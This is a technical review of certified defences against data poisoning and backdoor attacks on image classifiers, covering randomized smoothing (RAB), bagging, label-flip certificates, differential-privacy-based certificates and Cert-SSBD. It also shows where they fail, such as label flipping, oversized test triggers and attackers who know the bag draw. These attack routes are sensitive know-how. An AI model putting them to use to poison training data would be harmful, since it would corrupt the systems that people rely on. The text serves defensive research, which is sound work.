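RAB's guarantee compares the ensemble with a reference ensemble on the same triggered image. The reference ensemble's training set lacks the pattern but keeps the attacker's labels. Weber and colleagues sometimes describe the result as the prediction of a model trained on the clean training set, but their formal definition requires only the features to be clean.

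The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how well the reference ensemble would do. In the road-sign example, its training set would contain some ordinary stop signs labelled "speed limit", and it would have to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it. With only a few false labels and a small square, it would probably still recognise the stop sign. But the certificate doesn't prove this, and the reference ensemble may fail under two kinds of attack.

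RAB doesn't defend against label flipping, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who changes labels without adding a pattern has moved the features by a distance of zero, which is inside every certified radius. The ensemble and the reference ensemble then have identical training sets, so the guarantee holds but offers no protection.

The other is a trigger strong enough to fool a model that has never seen it. The certificate doesn't limit the size of the trigger in the test image, because both ensembles being compared are tested with the same trigger. An attacker could put a faint pattern in the training images and a much stronger one in the test image, and the certificate would hold even if both ensembles gave the wrong answer.

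These gaps don't inflate the percentages in the table, which count only certified predictions that are also correct. They matter in deployment, where the defender doesn't know the correct answer and may take the certificate as a sign that the attacker had no effect.

RAB could apparently have extended its certificate to a trigger on the test image with almost no loss of radius. The paper's general theorem allows noise and tampering on the test image too. If the test noise has the same standard deviation as the training noise, a trigger of the same size as the training pattern counts as one more poisoned image, so √(r + 1) replaces √r in the radius. With 100 poisoned images, the radius shrinks by half a percent. RAB already adds noise of this kind to the test image, although the defender would have to assume that noise seeded by a hash behaves like fresh random noise. The resulting certificate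 would compare the prediction on the triggered image with the reference ensemble's prediction on the clean image. Its size limit would also apply to the trigger, so it would not cover a large yellow square.

Gaussian noise on the pixels does not hide a false label, so the defender would have to randomise the labels as well, as Wang and colleagues did. Weber and colleagues leave a combined defence to future work and expect it to require substantial changes to both methods.

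### Nearest neighbours: an exact vote

For some simple learners, the defender can calculate the vote share directly, without training an ensemble. Weber and colleagues show how to do this for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k training examples most similar to the test input and predicts the majority label among them.

When Gaussian noise is added to every training example, the squared distance from each one to the test input follows a known distribution, independently of the others. The algorithm groups the distances into 200 levels, then goes through the training examples one at a time to compute the probability of each possible combination of labels among the k nearest. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that favour a class gives its exact vote share. The certificate is therefore deterministic, with no failure probability alpha and no ceiling set by the number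 of samples.

The computing time grows with the square of the number of training examples and exponentially with the number of classes. With k = 3, certifying one input took 2.5 seconds. This was two to three times as fast as RAB with neural networks on MNIST, and six to seven times as fast on CIFAR-10.

The method did best on Spambase, a dataset that describes each email by 57 numbers. Ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, and against the one-pixel attack (presumably a change to one of the numbers) it certified 36.4% of the inputs that had fooled an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. It did much worse on images, with certified accuracy of 0.8% on MNIST and 1.8% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier got only 18.8% of clean images right. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise photographs, and eliminating sampling error doesn't fix that. Nearest neighbours over features from a trained network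 might do better, but the certificate would then hold only if nobody had tampered with the network.

### Linear classifiers and flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid sampling for a different attacker, who can change only the labels. They use a linear classifier on top of fixed features, such as the output of a network trained on other data, and fit it by least squares. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, the classifier's output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels:

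output = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

The weights a depend only on the features, so the defender can calculate them without the labels. The prediction is class 1 if the output is at least one half.

Now flip each label at random with probability q. The vote share of class 1 is the probability that a sum of independent random terms is at least one half, and there are standard ways to bound such a probability without simulating it. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Chernoff bound, which takes a short numerical minimisation over one variable for each test input. It gives a guaranteed lower limit p on the leading class's vote share, and the prediction then withstands any r label flips with

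r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

On most of the datasets tested, certifying an input took about as long as classifying it with a neural network. The formula is not tight, since a slower calculation that exactly counts the possible combinations of flips certifies about twice as many flips for the same p.

Some of the guarantees against label flipping are much larger than those against backdoor attacks. In one test, classifiers were trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. An attacker who could flip at most 23 labels for each test image could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, with features learned without labels, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training set. Smoothing can noticeably lower ordinary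 accuracy, which on 1s and 7s was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

Sampling could never have produced the dog-and-fish result at that noise level. With q = 0.0001, the random noise flips no labels in most copies of the training set, so nearly every sampled model would agree. But to certify 23 flips, even with the tight calculation, the defender has to show that the vote share is within about 10⁻⁹² of 1, which would take more than 10⁹² unanimous models. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library to represent such numbers. A defender who samples therefore has to use noise strong enough that the attack changes the odds only modestly, and noise that strong damages the models. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they flipped a tenth of all their pixels and labels. Calculating the vote share instead makes it possible to use very weak noise,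 which on the dog-and-fish images gave much stronger certificates with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

The certificate applies only to a linear learner whose features come from a source the attacker can't influence. If the defender learned the features from the poisoned labels, changing a label would change the features too, and the proof would no longer apply. The training and test images also have to be clean, so the certificate doesn't cover a trigger. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it also works against attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct, because an image that no longer matches its label is equivalent to a wrong label. This doesn't follow from their proof, because the weights in the sum depend on all of the training features, so altering one image can change the influence of every label.

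For ordinary deep networks, nobody has an equally simple formula for the vote share. Rose and Oprea, who still train thousands of models, suggest that closed-form solutions like these might reduce the computation. Research on label attacks has continued, for example in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), but a certificate that covers only labels does not cover the trigger.

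## Training on random subsets: bagging

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) keeps poisoned images out of most models' training data instead of masking them with noise. Each model trains on a "bag" of k examples, drawn at random with replacement from the n examples in the training set, and the ensemble predicts by majority vote. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 1996, and people mostly use it to reduce overfitting. Jia and colleagues proved that it also gives a certificate against trigger-less poisoning, for any base learner. They assume an attacker who can rewrite an example completely, including its label, and can also insert and delete examples.

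### Deriving the certificate

Suppose the attacker replaces r of the n examples. One random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a bag of k draws contains at least one of them with probability

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k

Every possible bag then falls into one of three groups.

| Contents of the bag | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least one original that the attacker replaces | q | 0 |
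| At least one poisoned replacement | 0 | q |
| Only untouched examples | 1 − q | 1 − q |

The attack doesn't affect a model trained only on untouched examples, so it can change at most a share q of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes were for the leading class, whose share drops from p_A to p_A − q. With two classes, the prediction is safe if

p_A − q > 1/2

With more classes, the lost votes might all go to the runner-up, and the condition becomes p_A − q > p_B + q.

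MNIST has 60,000 training images. With bags of k = 100 images and a vote share of exactly 1, the two-class condition holds as long as fewer than half of the bags contain a poisoned image, which allows up to 414 images to be replaced.

Jia and colleagues prove that this certificate is tight if nothing is known about the base learner. In the worst case, the learner changes its vote whenever its bag contains even one poisoned example. With 414 replacements, about 70% of the poisoned bags contain only one poisoned image among their 100. Many real networks would presumably give the same answer despite one bad image, but the proof can't assume this.

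Replacement is the attacker's best option. Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy was the same whether the attacker could only replace examples or could also insert and delete them. Deletion alone is much weaker because it adds no example that could shift votes to another class. By their formulas, a prediction on which 1,000 models all agree can be certified against about 1,950 deletions but only 393 replacements, after a correction for testing 10,000 images with ten classes.

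### More models or smaller bags

The table gives the number of replacements that bagging can certify for one input with n = 60,000, k = 100, two classes and alpha = 0.001.

| Models (N) | All agree | 60% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 139 | none |
| 100 | 339 | none |
| 1,000 | 406 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 413 | 53 |
| Exact vote share | 414 | 63 |

With bagging, 1,000 models that vote unanimously already certify 98% of the largest possible radius. Training more adds almost nothing, because the radius depends on the vote share itself, which can't exceed 1. With Gaussian noise, more models would keep enlarging the radius, though very slowly. If only 60% of the bagged models agree, 1,000 models certify only half the radius that knowing the exact vote share would.

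Only smaller bags can raise the ceiling of 414. For a perfect vote, the certified radius is about 0.69n/k, so halving the bag size k doubles the radius. The radius also grows in proportion to the training set size n, whereas RAB's certificate covers the same number of images regardless of n.

Smaller bags make worse models, though. With k = 1, a unanimous vote would withstand the replacement of almost half the training set, but a model trained on a single image can only learn to predict that image's label. The defender therefore has to find a k at which the models are still good enough to agree.

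### Results on MNIST

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with alpha = 0.001 shared across all 10,000 test images. With k = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 poisoned images (0.17% of the training set).

Zhang and colleagues later ran bagging as a baseline for BagFlip on MNIST images with coarser pixel values. They used bag sizes of k = 100 and k = 80, which shows the effect of k.

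| Poisoning fraction | Certified accuracy, k = 100 | Certified accuracy, k = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| 0.13% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| 0.27% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| 0.40% | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| 0.53% | 61.5% | 68.1% |
| 0.83% | 0% | 0% |

With the smaller bags, certified accuracy is about one percentage point lower without poisoning and nearly seven points higher at a poisoning fraction of 0.53%. With k = 100, it drops to zero after 0.66%, which matches the ceiling of 393 images for 1,000 unanimous models. Training infinitely many models would raise that ceiling only to 0.69%.

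Jia and colleagues varied each setting separately. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing the bag size k raised accuracy without poisoning but made certified accuracy fall faster as the poisoning increased. Certified accuracy rose with N and alpha, although alpha made relatively little difference.

Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with Wang and colleagues' random flipping on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. With k = 50, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisoned images, and random flipping had 0%. The comparison favours bagging because the attacker could rewrite whole images. Random flipping counts changed pixels and labels, so each poisoned image counted as 785 changes. Bagging doesn't have this advantage against an attacker who changes one pixel in each of many images, because it treats an image with one changed pixel as completely replaced.

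### The cost of training on bags

Bagging needs as many models as the noise methods do, but each one trains on very little data. The MNIST experiments with k = 100 use 1,000 bags of 100 images, or 100,000 images in total. Training all 1,000 models would therefore process less than twice as many images as training one ordinary network on the full training set, if every model made the same number of passes over its data.

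In practice the saving is smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that bagging took about as long to train as BagFlip, nearly a minute for each bag of 100 MNIST images. Most of that time is probably spent on start-up overhead or on many passes over the same few images. Jia and colleagues did find bagging faster than methods that train every model on the full dataset. They ran it on a server with eight GPUs, and the models can train in parallel because none depends on another.

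With bagging, converting votes into radii takes very little computation. Zhang and colleagues built bagging's table of radii for MNIST in 16 seconds, compared with two hours for BagFlip's.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Photographs need larger bags. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Jia and colleagues set k = 500 and trained ResNet-20 networks. At that bag size, even if all 1,000 models agree on a prediction, it can be certified against at most 65 replaced training examples, or 0.13% of the training set.

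Jia and colleagues got much higher certified accuracy by training only a classifier on top of features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Bags of 100 images were then large enough to train the classifier, which raises the ceiling to 327 replacements. They had to assume that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, tested the same certificate on CIFAR-10 with only 100 models and no pretraining, again with 500 images per bag. The ensemble classified 62.5% of the test images correctly. Certified accuracy was 14.0% against five changes to the training set and 3.6% against 25.

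Much of that loss seems to come from sampling. If the defender knew the vote shares exactly, certifying five changes would require a lead of about 10 percentage points, which is 55% of the vote when only two classes receive votes. With 100 models and the correction for many images and classes, certification requires about 83% of the vote. With 1,000 models, it would require about 64%.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how many images have a large enough lead. They split the training set into 100 disjoint parts of about 500 images and trained one model on each. That ensemble classified 54% of the test images correctly with a lead of about 10 votes or more. If the vote shares for random bags are similar, using a very large number of models would raise certified accuracy against five changes from 14% to about 54%. The number of models therefore matters far more on CIFAR-10,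 where the votes are often close, than for unanimous votes. Even 54% would be modest, though, because five changes are only 0.01% of the training set.

### One attack against the whole test set

Certified accuracy assumes a separate worst-case attack for each test image, but a real attacker has to use one poisoned training set against all of them.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which three models vote on three test images and the attacker can control any one model. Each vote is two to one, with a different model in the minority each time. The attacker can overturn any single prediction by taking over a model in its majority, so none of the three can be certified individually. But taking over a model doesn't change the prediction on which that model was already in the minority, so at least one of the three always survives. A collective certificate guarantees a minimum number of predictions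 that survive any one attack.

To compute it for bagging, Chen and colleagues treat the bags as fixed and known. They search for the set of training examples whose replacement would overturn the most predictions, assuming that the attacker fully controls every model whose bag contains one of those examples. The search is an integer programme that is NP-hard to solve exactly, so it can take far too long on a large test set. They therefore split the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the overturned predictions. The result is still a valid guarantee but may be weaker than the exact one. With groups of one image, the method reduces to the usual certificate.

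The table shows their results for 100 models and five changes. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the rows marked "one model per image", a hash of each training image determines which model is trained on it.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Certified separately | Certified collectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random bags | 87.6% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one model per image | 87.6% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
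| CIFAR-10, random bags | 62.5% | 18.8% | 23.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one model per image | 62.5% | 54.0% | 55.7% |

Assuming a fresh attack for every test image lowers certified accuracy by up to about five percentage points here, and by seven in a similar CIFAR-10 test with 50 models. The true reduction may be larger, because Chen and colleagues limited the solver's time. How the training images are divided among the models matters much more. On CIFAR-10, giving each training image to only one model raised accuracy, certified separately for each test image, by 35 points.

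A collective certificate gives the number of predictions that would stay the same under an attack, without identifying them. This is useful to someone who cares about overall accuracy, but not to a person whose parole depends on a single prediction.

### Known bags and secret bags

Chen and colleagues rank Jia and colleagues' probabilistic certificate below both of their own certificates for random bags. With 100 models on the two image datasets, this ranking holds at five changes but not at ten. At ten, both of Chen and colleagues' certificates for random bags fall to zero, while the probabilistic one still gives 66.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 10.5% on CIFAR-10.

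The difference comes from what the attacker knows. Random drawing puts some images in many more bags than others, so an attacker who knows the bags can poison the images that appear most often. Ten of those are enough to reach more than half of the 100 models. Jia and colleagues' certificate instead applies to the majority vote over all possible random bags, in which every training image is equally likely to appear.

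A deployed ensemble has a finite number of bags, so the defender should keep the random draw unpredictable. With 1,000 bags of 100 MNIST images each, about half of the bags would contain at least one of the 100 most frequently drawn images. An attacker who could predict the draw might therefore overturn a unanimous vote with roughly 100 poisoned images, even though the certificate for that vote would cover 393.

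### The trigger

Bagging alone does not certify a prediction against a trigger in the test input. The proof relies on models trained without poisoned data voting the same way before and after the attack, but the trigger changes the input to every model, so their votes can change too. Rose and Oprea's framework combines random subsets with noise on the features and labels. Bagging is the special case without the noise, so nothing masks the difference between a clean image and a triggered one.

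A defender can still compute a bagging certificate for an input that contains a trigger. Like RAB's certificate, it compares the prediction with that of a reference ensemble on the same triggered input, but bagging's reference ensemble trains on the original labels as well as the original images.

The attack makes this certificate harder to get, because the defender's count includes the poisoned models' votes for the attacker's class. Suppose every unpoisoned model classifies the triggered input correctly and every poisoned one gets it wrong. With n = 60,000, k = 100, two classes and exact vote shares, the defender could still get a certificate that covers the attack with up to 172 poisoned images, compared with 414 if every model voted correctly.

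## Certificates derived from differential privacy

The defences described so far randomise the data and then train as usual. Other certificates rely on training methods that are random. Researchers designed these methods for differential privacy, which protects the people whose records are in a dataset by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. The same limit applies to a poisoned record, so private training offers some protection against poisoning.

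### From privacy to a certified radius

A private training method M adds randomness during training, so the same dataset can produce many different models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small amount added to the bound on probabilities, which can be zero. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, changing one training example can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. With ε = 1, the maximum factor is 2.72.

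To get a certificate, let S be the set of models that assign a given class to the test input. The probability of S is that class's vote share, so changing one example can multiply or divide the vote share by at most e^ε. Changing r examples amounts to making r single-example changes in a row, so the factor becomes at most e^(rε), a property called group privacy.

With two classes, the leading class keeps a share of at least p_A e^(−rε), and the other class gets at most (1 − p_A) e^(rε). The prediction is safe while the leading class's share is the larger of the two, which means that

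r < ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) / (2ε)

If 1,000 models vote unanimously and alpha is 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9931 and the right-hand side is 2.49/ε. The defender can therefore certify two changed examples with ε = 1, or 24 with ε = 0.1.

This simple formula wastes almost half of the radius. With ε = 1 and three changes, it allows for the leading class to have 5% of the vote and the other class 14%, although two classes must share 100%. It is enough to check that the other class stays below one half, which gives

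r < ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))) / ε

The same unanimous vote then certifies 4 changes with ε = 1 and 42 with ε = 0.1. Training ten times as many models would raise this limit by only 2.3/ε.

Reducing ε doesn't always strengthen the certificate, because stronger privacy requires more noise in training, which may make the models disagree more. If training with ε = 0.1 lowered the bound on p_A to 0.6, the defender could certify only two changes, fewer than with ε = 1 and a unanimous vote.

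The design of the training method determines ε, so the defender doesn't need to measure it. But the vote share depends on the data and the test input, so the defender still has to estimate it from N private training runs, as with the other methods. The certificate requires only that each run be private. The ensemble as a whole is much less private: if each of 1,000 models has ε = 0.1, the standard guarantee for releasing all of them is ε = 100.

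### Limiting the average damage

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require training many models, but it covers an average outcome rather than a particular prediction. They score the trained model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. If the score is never negative and δ = 0, changing k examples can reduce its expected value by a factor of at most e^(kε). To reduce it by a factor of τ, the attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε examples. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected score takes at least 7 changes, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. With ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3.

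The bound on a vote share is a special case. If the cost is 1 when the model classifies a given input correctly and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the vote share of the correct class.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two linear learners, private logistic regression and private ridge regression. In one logistic regression experiment, the data described 310 orthopaedic patients, ε was 0.1, and the attacker tried to get ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae classified as normal. Altering the features of up to 100 records brought the average loss, measured against the attacker's chosen labels, below the level at which a model starts to predict the wrong label. In a ridge regression experiment with ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine samples was enough to raise the predicted quality of a poor wine substantially.

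These attacks are consistent with the theorem, which offers almost no protection at that scale. With ε = 0.1, 100 changes could in principle cut the expected cost by a factor of 22,000, but the attacks always did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it is based only on the privacy guarantee and not on how the particular learner works. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that privacy audits have found a similar gap between what attackers achieve and what the guarantee permits.

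### Poisoned users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. One malicious user may control thousands of training examples, so counting changed examples isn't very informative. Xie, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, apply group privacy to users instead. If the method is private with respect to one user's entire contribution, then k malicious users can multiply a probability by at most e^(kε), plus an allowance of

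δ_k = δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

They apply this to the average confidence that the models give each class, not to the share of models that vote for it. If F_A and F_B are the average confidences in the leading class and the runner-up, the prediction is safe while

e^(−kε) (F_A − δ_k) > e^(kε) F_B + δ_k

The allowance δ_k can grow quickly with the number of users. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it is 0.0003 for four users, 0.13 for ten and 0.95 for twelve, where the privacy guarantee excludes almost nothing. The certificate is also harder to obtain than one for single examples with the same ε, because the training noise has to hide everything a user contributes.

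### Private training of neural networks

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which repeats the following steps thousands of times.

1. Pick a random batch, including each training example with a small probability γ.
2. Compute each example's gradient, which is the direction in which that example would push the model's weights. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shorten it to the limit.
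3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ times the limit, and update the model.

Most batches contain no poisoned examples. When one does appear, the limit restricts its effect and the noise partly hides it. Group privacy makes little use of these facts because it applies a guarantee for one example r times. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) instead directly compares training on two datasets that differ in r examples. It describes the resulting guarantees as "more than twice as large" as earlier ones.

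However, their proof contains an error, according to an appendix of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues (2026). Liu and colleagues assume that r changed examples can together shift the sum of gradients by at most the limit for one example, but each of them can shift it by that much. Correcting the error has the same effect as dividing the noise by r, which makes the certificate much weaker.

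The corrected version is too pessimistic because it treats any batch with at least one changed example as if it contained all r changed examples. In Saxena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch contains about 128 of the 50,000 images. If an attacker changes 100 images, about 23% of batches contain at least one of them, and 88% of those batches contain exactly one.

### Using the whole privacy profile

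A single pair (ε, δ) describes a private method incompletely. The same method satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a smaller δ for a larger ε. The privacy profile is the whole curve δ(ε), which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Saxena and colleagues calculate the profile for a given attack size and then use whichever ε gives the strongest guarantee. From the definition of privacy, the leading class's share under the attack is at least

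max over ε of e^(−ε) (p_A − δ(ε))

With two classes, the prediction is certified if this bound is above one half. For bagging, δ(0) is q, the probability that a bag contains a poisoned example, so setting ε = 0 gives the familiar p_A − q. The profile can be converted to and from the error rates in the guessing game behind randomized smoothing without losing information. It is built from the hockey-stick divergence, which is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

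The main advantage of profiles is that they are easy to combine. An attack's effect on each training step is expressed as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has a known distribution. These logarithms add up across steps, so standard privacy software can numerically calculate the total over thousands of steps. To allow for R additions or removals, Saxena and colleagues check every split separately, from all additions to all removals. This takes R + 1 calculations but gives a stronger guarantee than one curve that covers every split. They prove that the certificate for DP-SGD is tight if nothing is known about how the model's votes depend on the training steps.

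Saxena and colleagues plot the improvement over earlier analyses but don't state its size. Their settings allow a rough calculation. For CIFAR-10 they use σ = 3 and eight passes over the data, and they note that DP-SGD with these settings behaves much like simple Gaussian noise. The table gives the approximate number of additions or removals that 1,000 unanimous models could certify, with two classes and alpha = 0.001. These are theoretical maximums, not experimental results.

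| Analysis of the same training method | Certified changes |
|---|---|
| Group privacy with δ = 0.00001 | 28 |
| Group privacy with the best δ | 40 |
| Liu and colleagues' approach, without the correction (not valid) | 43 |
| Liu and colleagues' approach, corrected | 4 |
| Full privacy profile | 50 |

The full profile certifies over ten times as many changes as the corrected version of Liu and colleagues' approach, but only about 25% more than ordinary group privacy with a well-chosen δ. Much of the tenfold gain is therefore due to the weakness of the corrected baseline.

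Fifty changes amount to 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Since replacing an image takes one removal and one addition, this covers only about 25 replacements. Bagging with a pretrained network could certify at most 327 replacements on the same dataset, and Saxena and colleagues also start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. DP-SGD might still do better on images where bagged models disagree, because each private model can learn from the whole training set.

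More sampling would not close the gap, because the radius is nearly proportional to the normal quantile of the vote share, as in RAB. Doubling the training noise would double the radius if the models still agreed. Training for 15 passes instead of eight would reduce it to about 37 changes. For a fixed batch size and number of passes, the radius grows with the square root of the training set's size, so it scales better than RAB's radius but worse than bagging's.

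Each private model also takes a lot of computation to train. To improve accuracy, Saxena and colleagues use 50 randomly altered copies of every image whenever it appears in a batch, so eight passes over CIFAR-10 require about 20 million image computations per model. They acknowledge that training many models is computationally demanding, but point out that the defender can do it in advance and in parallel.

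### Which certificates cover a trigger

The guarantees from Ma and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues cover only changes to the training data. Private training limits the effect of poisoned examples on the distribution of models, but it doesn't limit how a given model reacts to changes in the test input. For an input that already contains a trigger, these certificates give only the same limited guarantee as bagging.

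Saxena and colleagues cover the trigger by adding Gaussian noise to the test image and treating that noise as one more random step. If the attack on the training set shifts the outcome by a standard deviations of noise, and the trigger shifts the test image by b standard deviations, the combined shift is approximately √(a² + b²). With 1,000 unanimous models, the combined shift has to stay below 2.46. Covering a trigger as large as one standard deviation of the test noise lowers the certified number of training changes only from about 50 to about 46. Accuracy may suffer more, because the models now have to agree on noisy images.

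They test this combination on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also apply the same idea to a cheaper training method. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) gives each training example to only one model, as in the design that did best in Chen and colleagues' tests. Saxena and colleagues treat the choice of a model as a random step and add noise to the test image as before. If R of the m models are poisoned, the trigger has size t and the test noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class keeps a share of at least

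(1 − R/m) Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/(1 − R/m)) − t/σ )

Suppose there are 100 models and the true vote share, averaged over the test noise, is 95%. The prediction then withstands ten poisoned models together with a trigger of up to 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ without poisoning. The defender trains each of the 100 models once, because the only remaining sampling is over noisy copies of the test image. But the certificate still covers only small triggers. With σ = 0.2, as in one of Saxena and colleagues' MNIST experiments, 1.45σ is 0.29, which is too small to cover even one white pixel on a black background.

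## Two attempts in 2025 to improve smoothing: noise fitted to each input, and language models

RAB adds noise of the same strength to every image. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes certified radii smaller than they could be, because some images lie much closer than others to the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Strong noise makes the models disagree about an image near the boundary, while an image far from it could tolerate more noise and have a larger radius.

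They checked this on a CIFAR-10 network with a one-pixel backdoor. For 2,000 triggered test images, they measured the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Most images needed a change of size 0.3 or less, but many needed more. They also varied the test noise for RAB models trained with σ = 1. The calculated radius peaked at about 1.5 for one MNIST digit, with test noise of 0.8, and at about 1.3 for another, with test noise near 0.9.

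### Fitting the noise

Cert-SSBD works as follows.

1. Give every training image the same starting noise strength, between 0.12 and 1. Estimate how the radius from RAB's formula changes with the noise strength σ for that image, and move σ a small step in the direction that increases the radius.
2. Add noise of the fitted strength to each training image and train a network. Repeat this for 1,000 models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 200 on ImageNette. As in RAB, each model stores a noise vector seeded by its hash.
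3. Fit σ to the test image in the same way, but with 100 steps. Each model scales its stored noise vector by this σ, adds it to the image and votes.
4. Put the vote bounds and the test image's σ into RAB's formula to get the radius.
5. Compare the result with earlier certificates and resolve any conflicts.

In training, Qiao and colleagues take only one step to fit the noise, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They show four test values of σ that started at 0.25 and ended between 0.236 and 0.311 after fitting. If fitting took the usual 100 steps, the average step changed σ by at most about 0.0006. The fitted training noise is therefore probably almost identical to the fixed noise it replaces.

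### Does the guarantee survive?

The smoothing proof requires the same noise distribution with and without the attack, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains for evasion attacks. Otherwise, the guesser can detect the attack by measuring the noise, even if the difference is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the noise on 10,000 images were 0.03% stronger with the attack, the total noise would be about 2.4 standard deviations higher than expected. That alone would use up nearly all of the 2.46 standard deviations that 1,000 unanimous models allow.

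Cert-SSBD fits the training noise to the poisoned data, so the clean data would receive slightly different noise. The proof does not account for this difference and uses a single σ throughout.

A larger problem is that the radius formula uses the test image's σ. The radius limits changes to the training images, and only noise on the training images can hide those changes. If the votes stay the same, raising a test image's σ from 0.25 to 0.311 increases its radius by 24%, even though no model has trained with more noise.

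The extra certification step doesn't fix either problem. It stores each certified test image with its label and a ball around it with the certified radius. If a new image lies inside a stored ball with a different label, it takes the stored label. If it lies outside but its own ball overlaps the stored one, the step shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.

This repair comes from work on evasion attacks, where the ball contains the altered versions of a test image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also fits noise to each test image, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample to its original certificate. Storing the balls prevents contradictory certificates. But in Cert-SSBD the radius measures changes to the training set, so a ball of that size around a test image has no clear meaning. Keeping such balls apart does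 not show that a different training set would give the same prediction. Qiao and colleagues observed no overlaps in their experiments, so the step didn't change their results.

A valid version seems possible if the defender trains with fixed noise, uses that noise strength in the formula, and lets each model set its own test noise. RAB's proof would apply because it allows a trained model to process the test image in any way. But the benefit might be small. For evasion attacks, *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports that the gain from fitted noise becomes "quite limited" once the certificate is valid.

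### The gain over RAB

The table gives the reported certified accuracy on clean test images for models trained on data poisoned by the one-pixel attack. Each figure is the best result across several noise levels.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, RAB | 99.8% | 99.1% | 55.8% | 0% |
| MNIST, Cert-SSBD | 99.8% | 99.3% | 86.5% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, RAB | 56.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 0% |
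| CIFAR-10, Cert-SSBD | 60.8% | 26.1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ImageNette, RAB | 52.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNette, Cert-SSBD | 72.5% | 32.1% | 5.1% | 0% |

RAB's sudden drop to zero on MNIST seems to occur at the largest radius a unanimous vote can certify. Cert-SSBD uses the same number of models, so it can certify a larger radius only with a different confidence bound or with a σ above 1 in the formula. One training step could hardly have raised σ that far, so a σ above 1 would have to come from the test image. In that case, Cert-SSBD's 43% at a radius of 1.75 is not a valid result.

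A tighter statistical bound may be a much simpler way to raise the ceiling. With σ = 1 and alpha = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson bound would let 1,000 unanimous models certify a radius of 2.46. Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser, gives 1.57 for 1,000 models and 1.12 for 200, consistent with where RAB drops to zero on MNIST and ImageNette. If the RAB baseline did use Hoeffding's inequality, switching to Clopper–Pearson would enlarge the radius of a unanimous vote by more than half, without any new training.

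The results on triggered images are harder to interpret. On MNIST, certified accuracy at radius zero is about 46.3% for both methods, although both classify almost every clean image correctly. The reported percentages fit a test set of 2,115 digits, the number of 0s and 1s in the MNIST test set. Of those, 980 (46.3%) are 0s, and 0 is the attacker's target. An ensemble that called every triggered digit a 0 would get this score. A perfect ensemble would also get it if the scoring used the attacker's labels instead of the true ones, so the score doesn't measure protection under either explanation.

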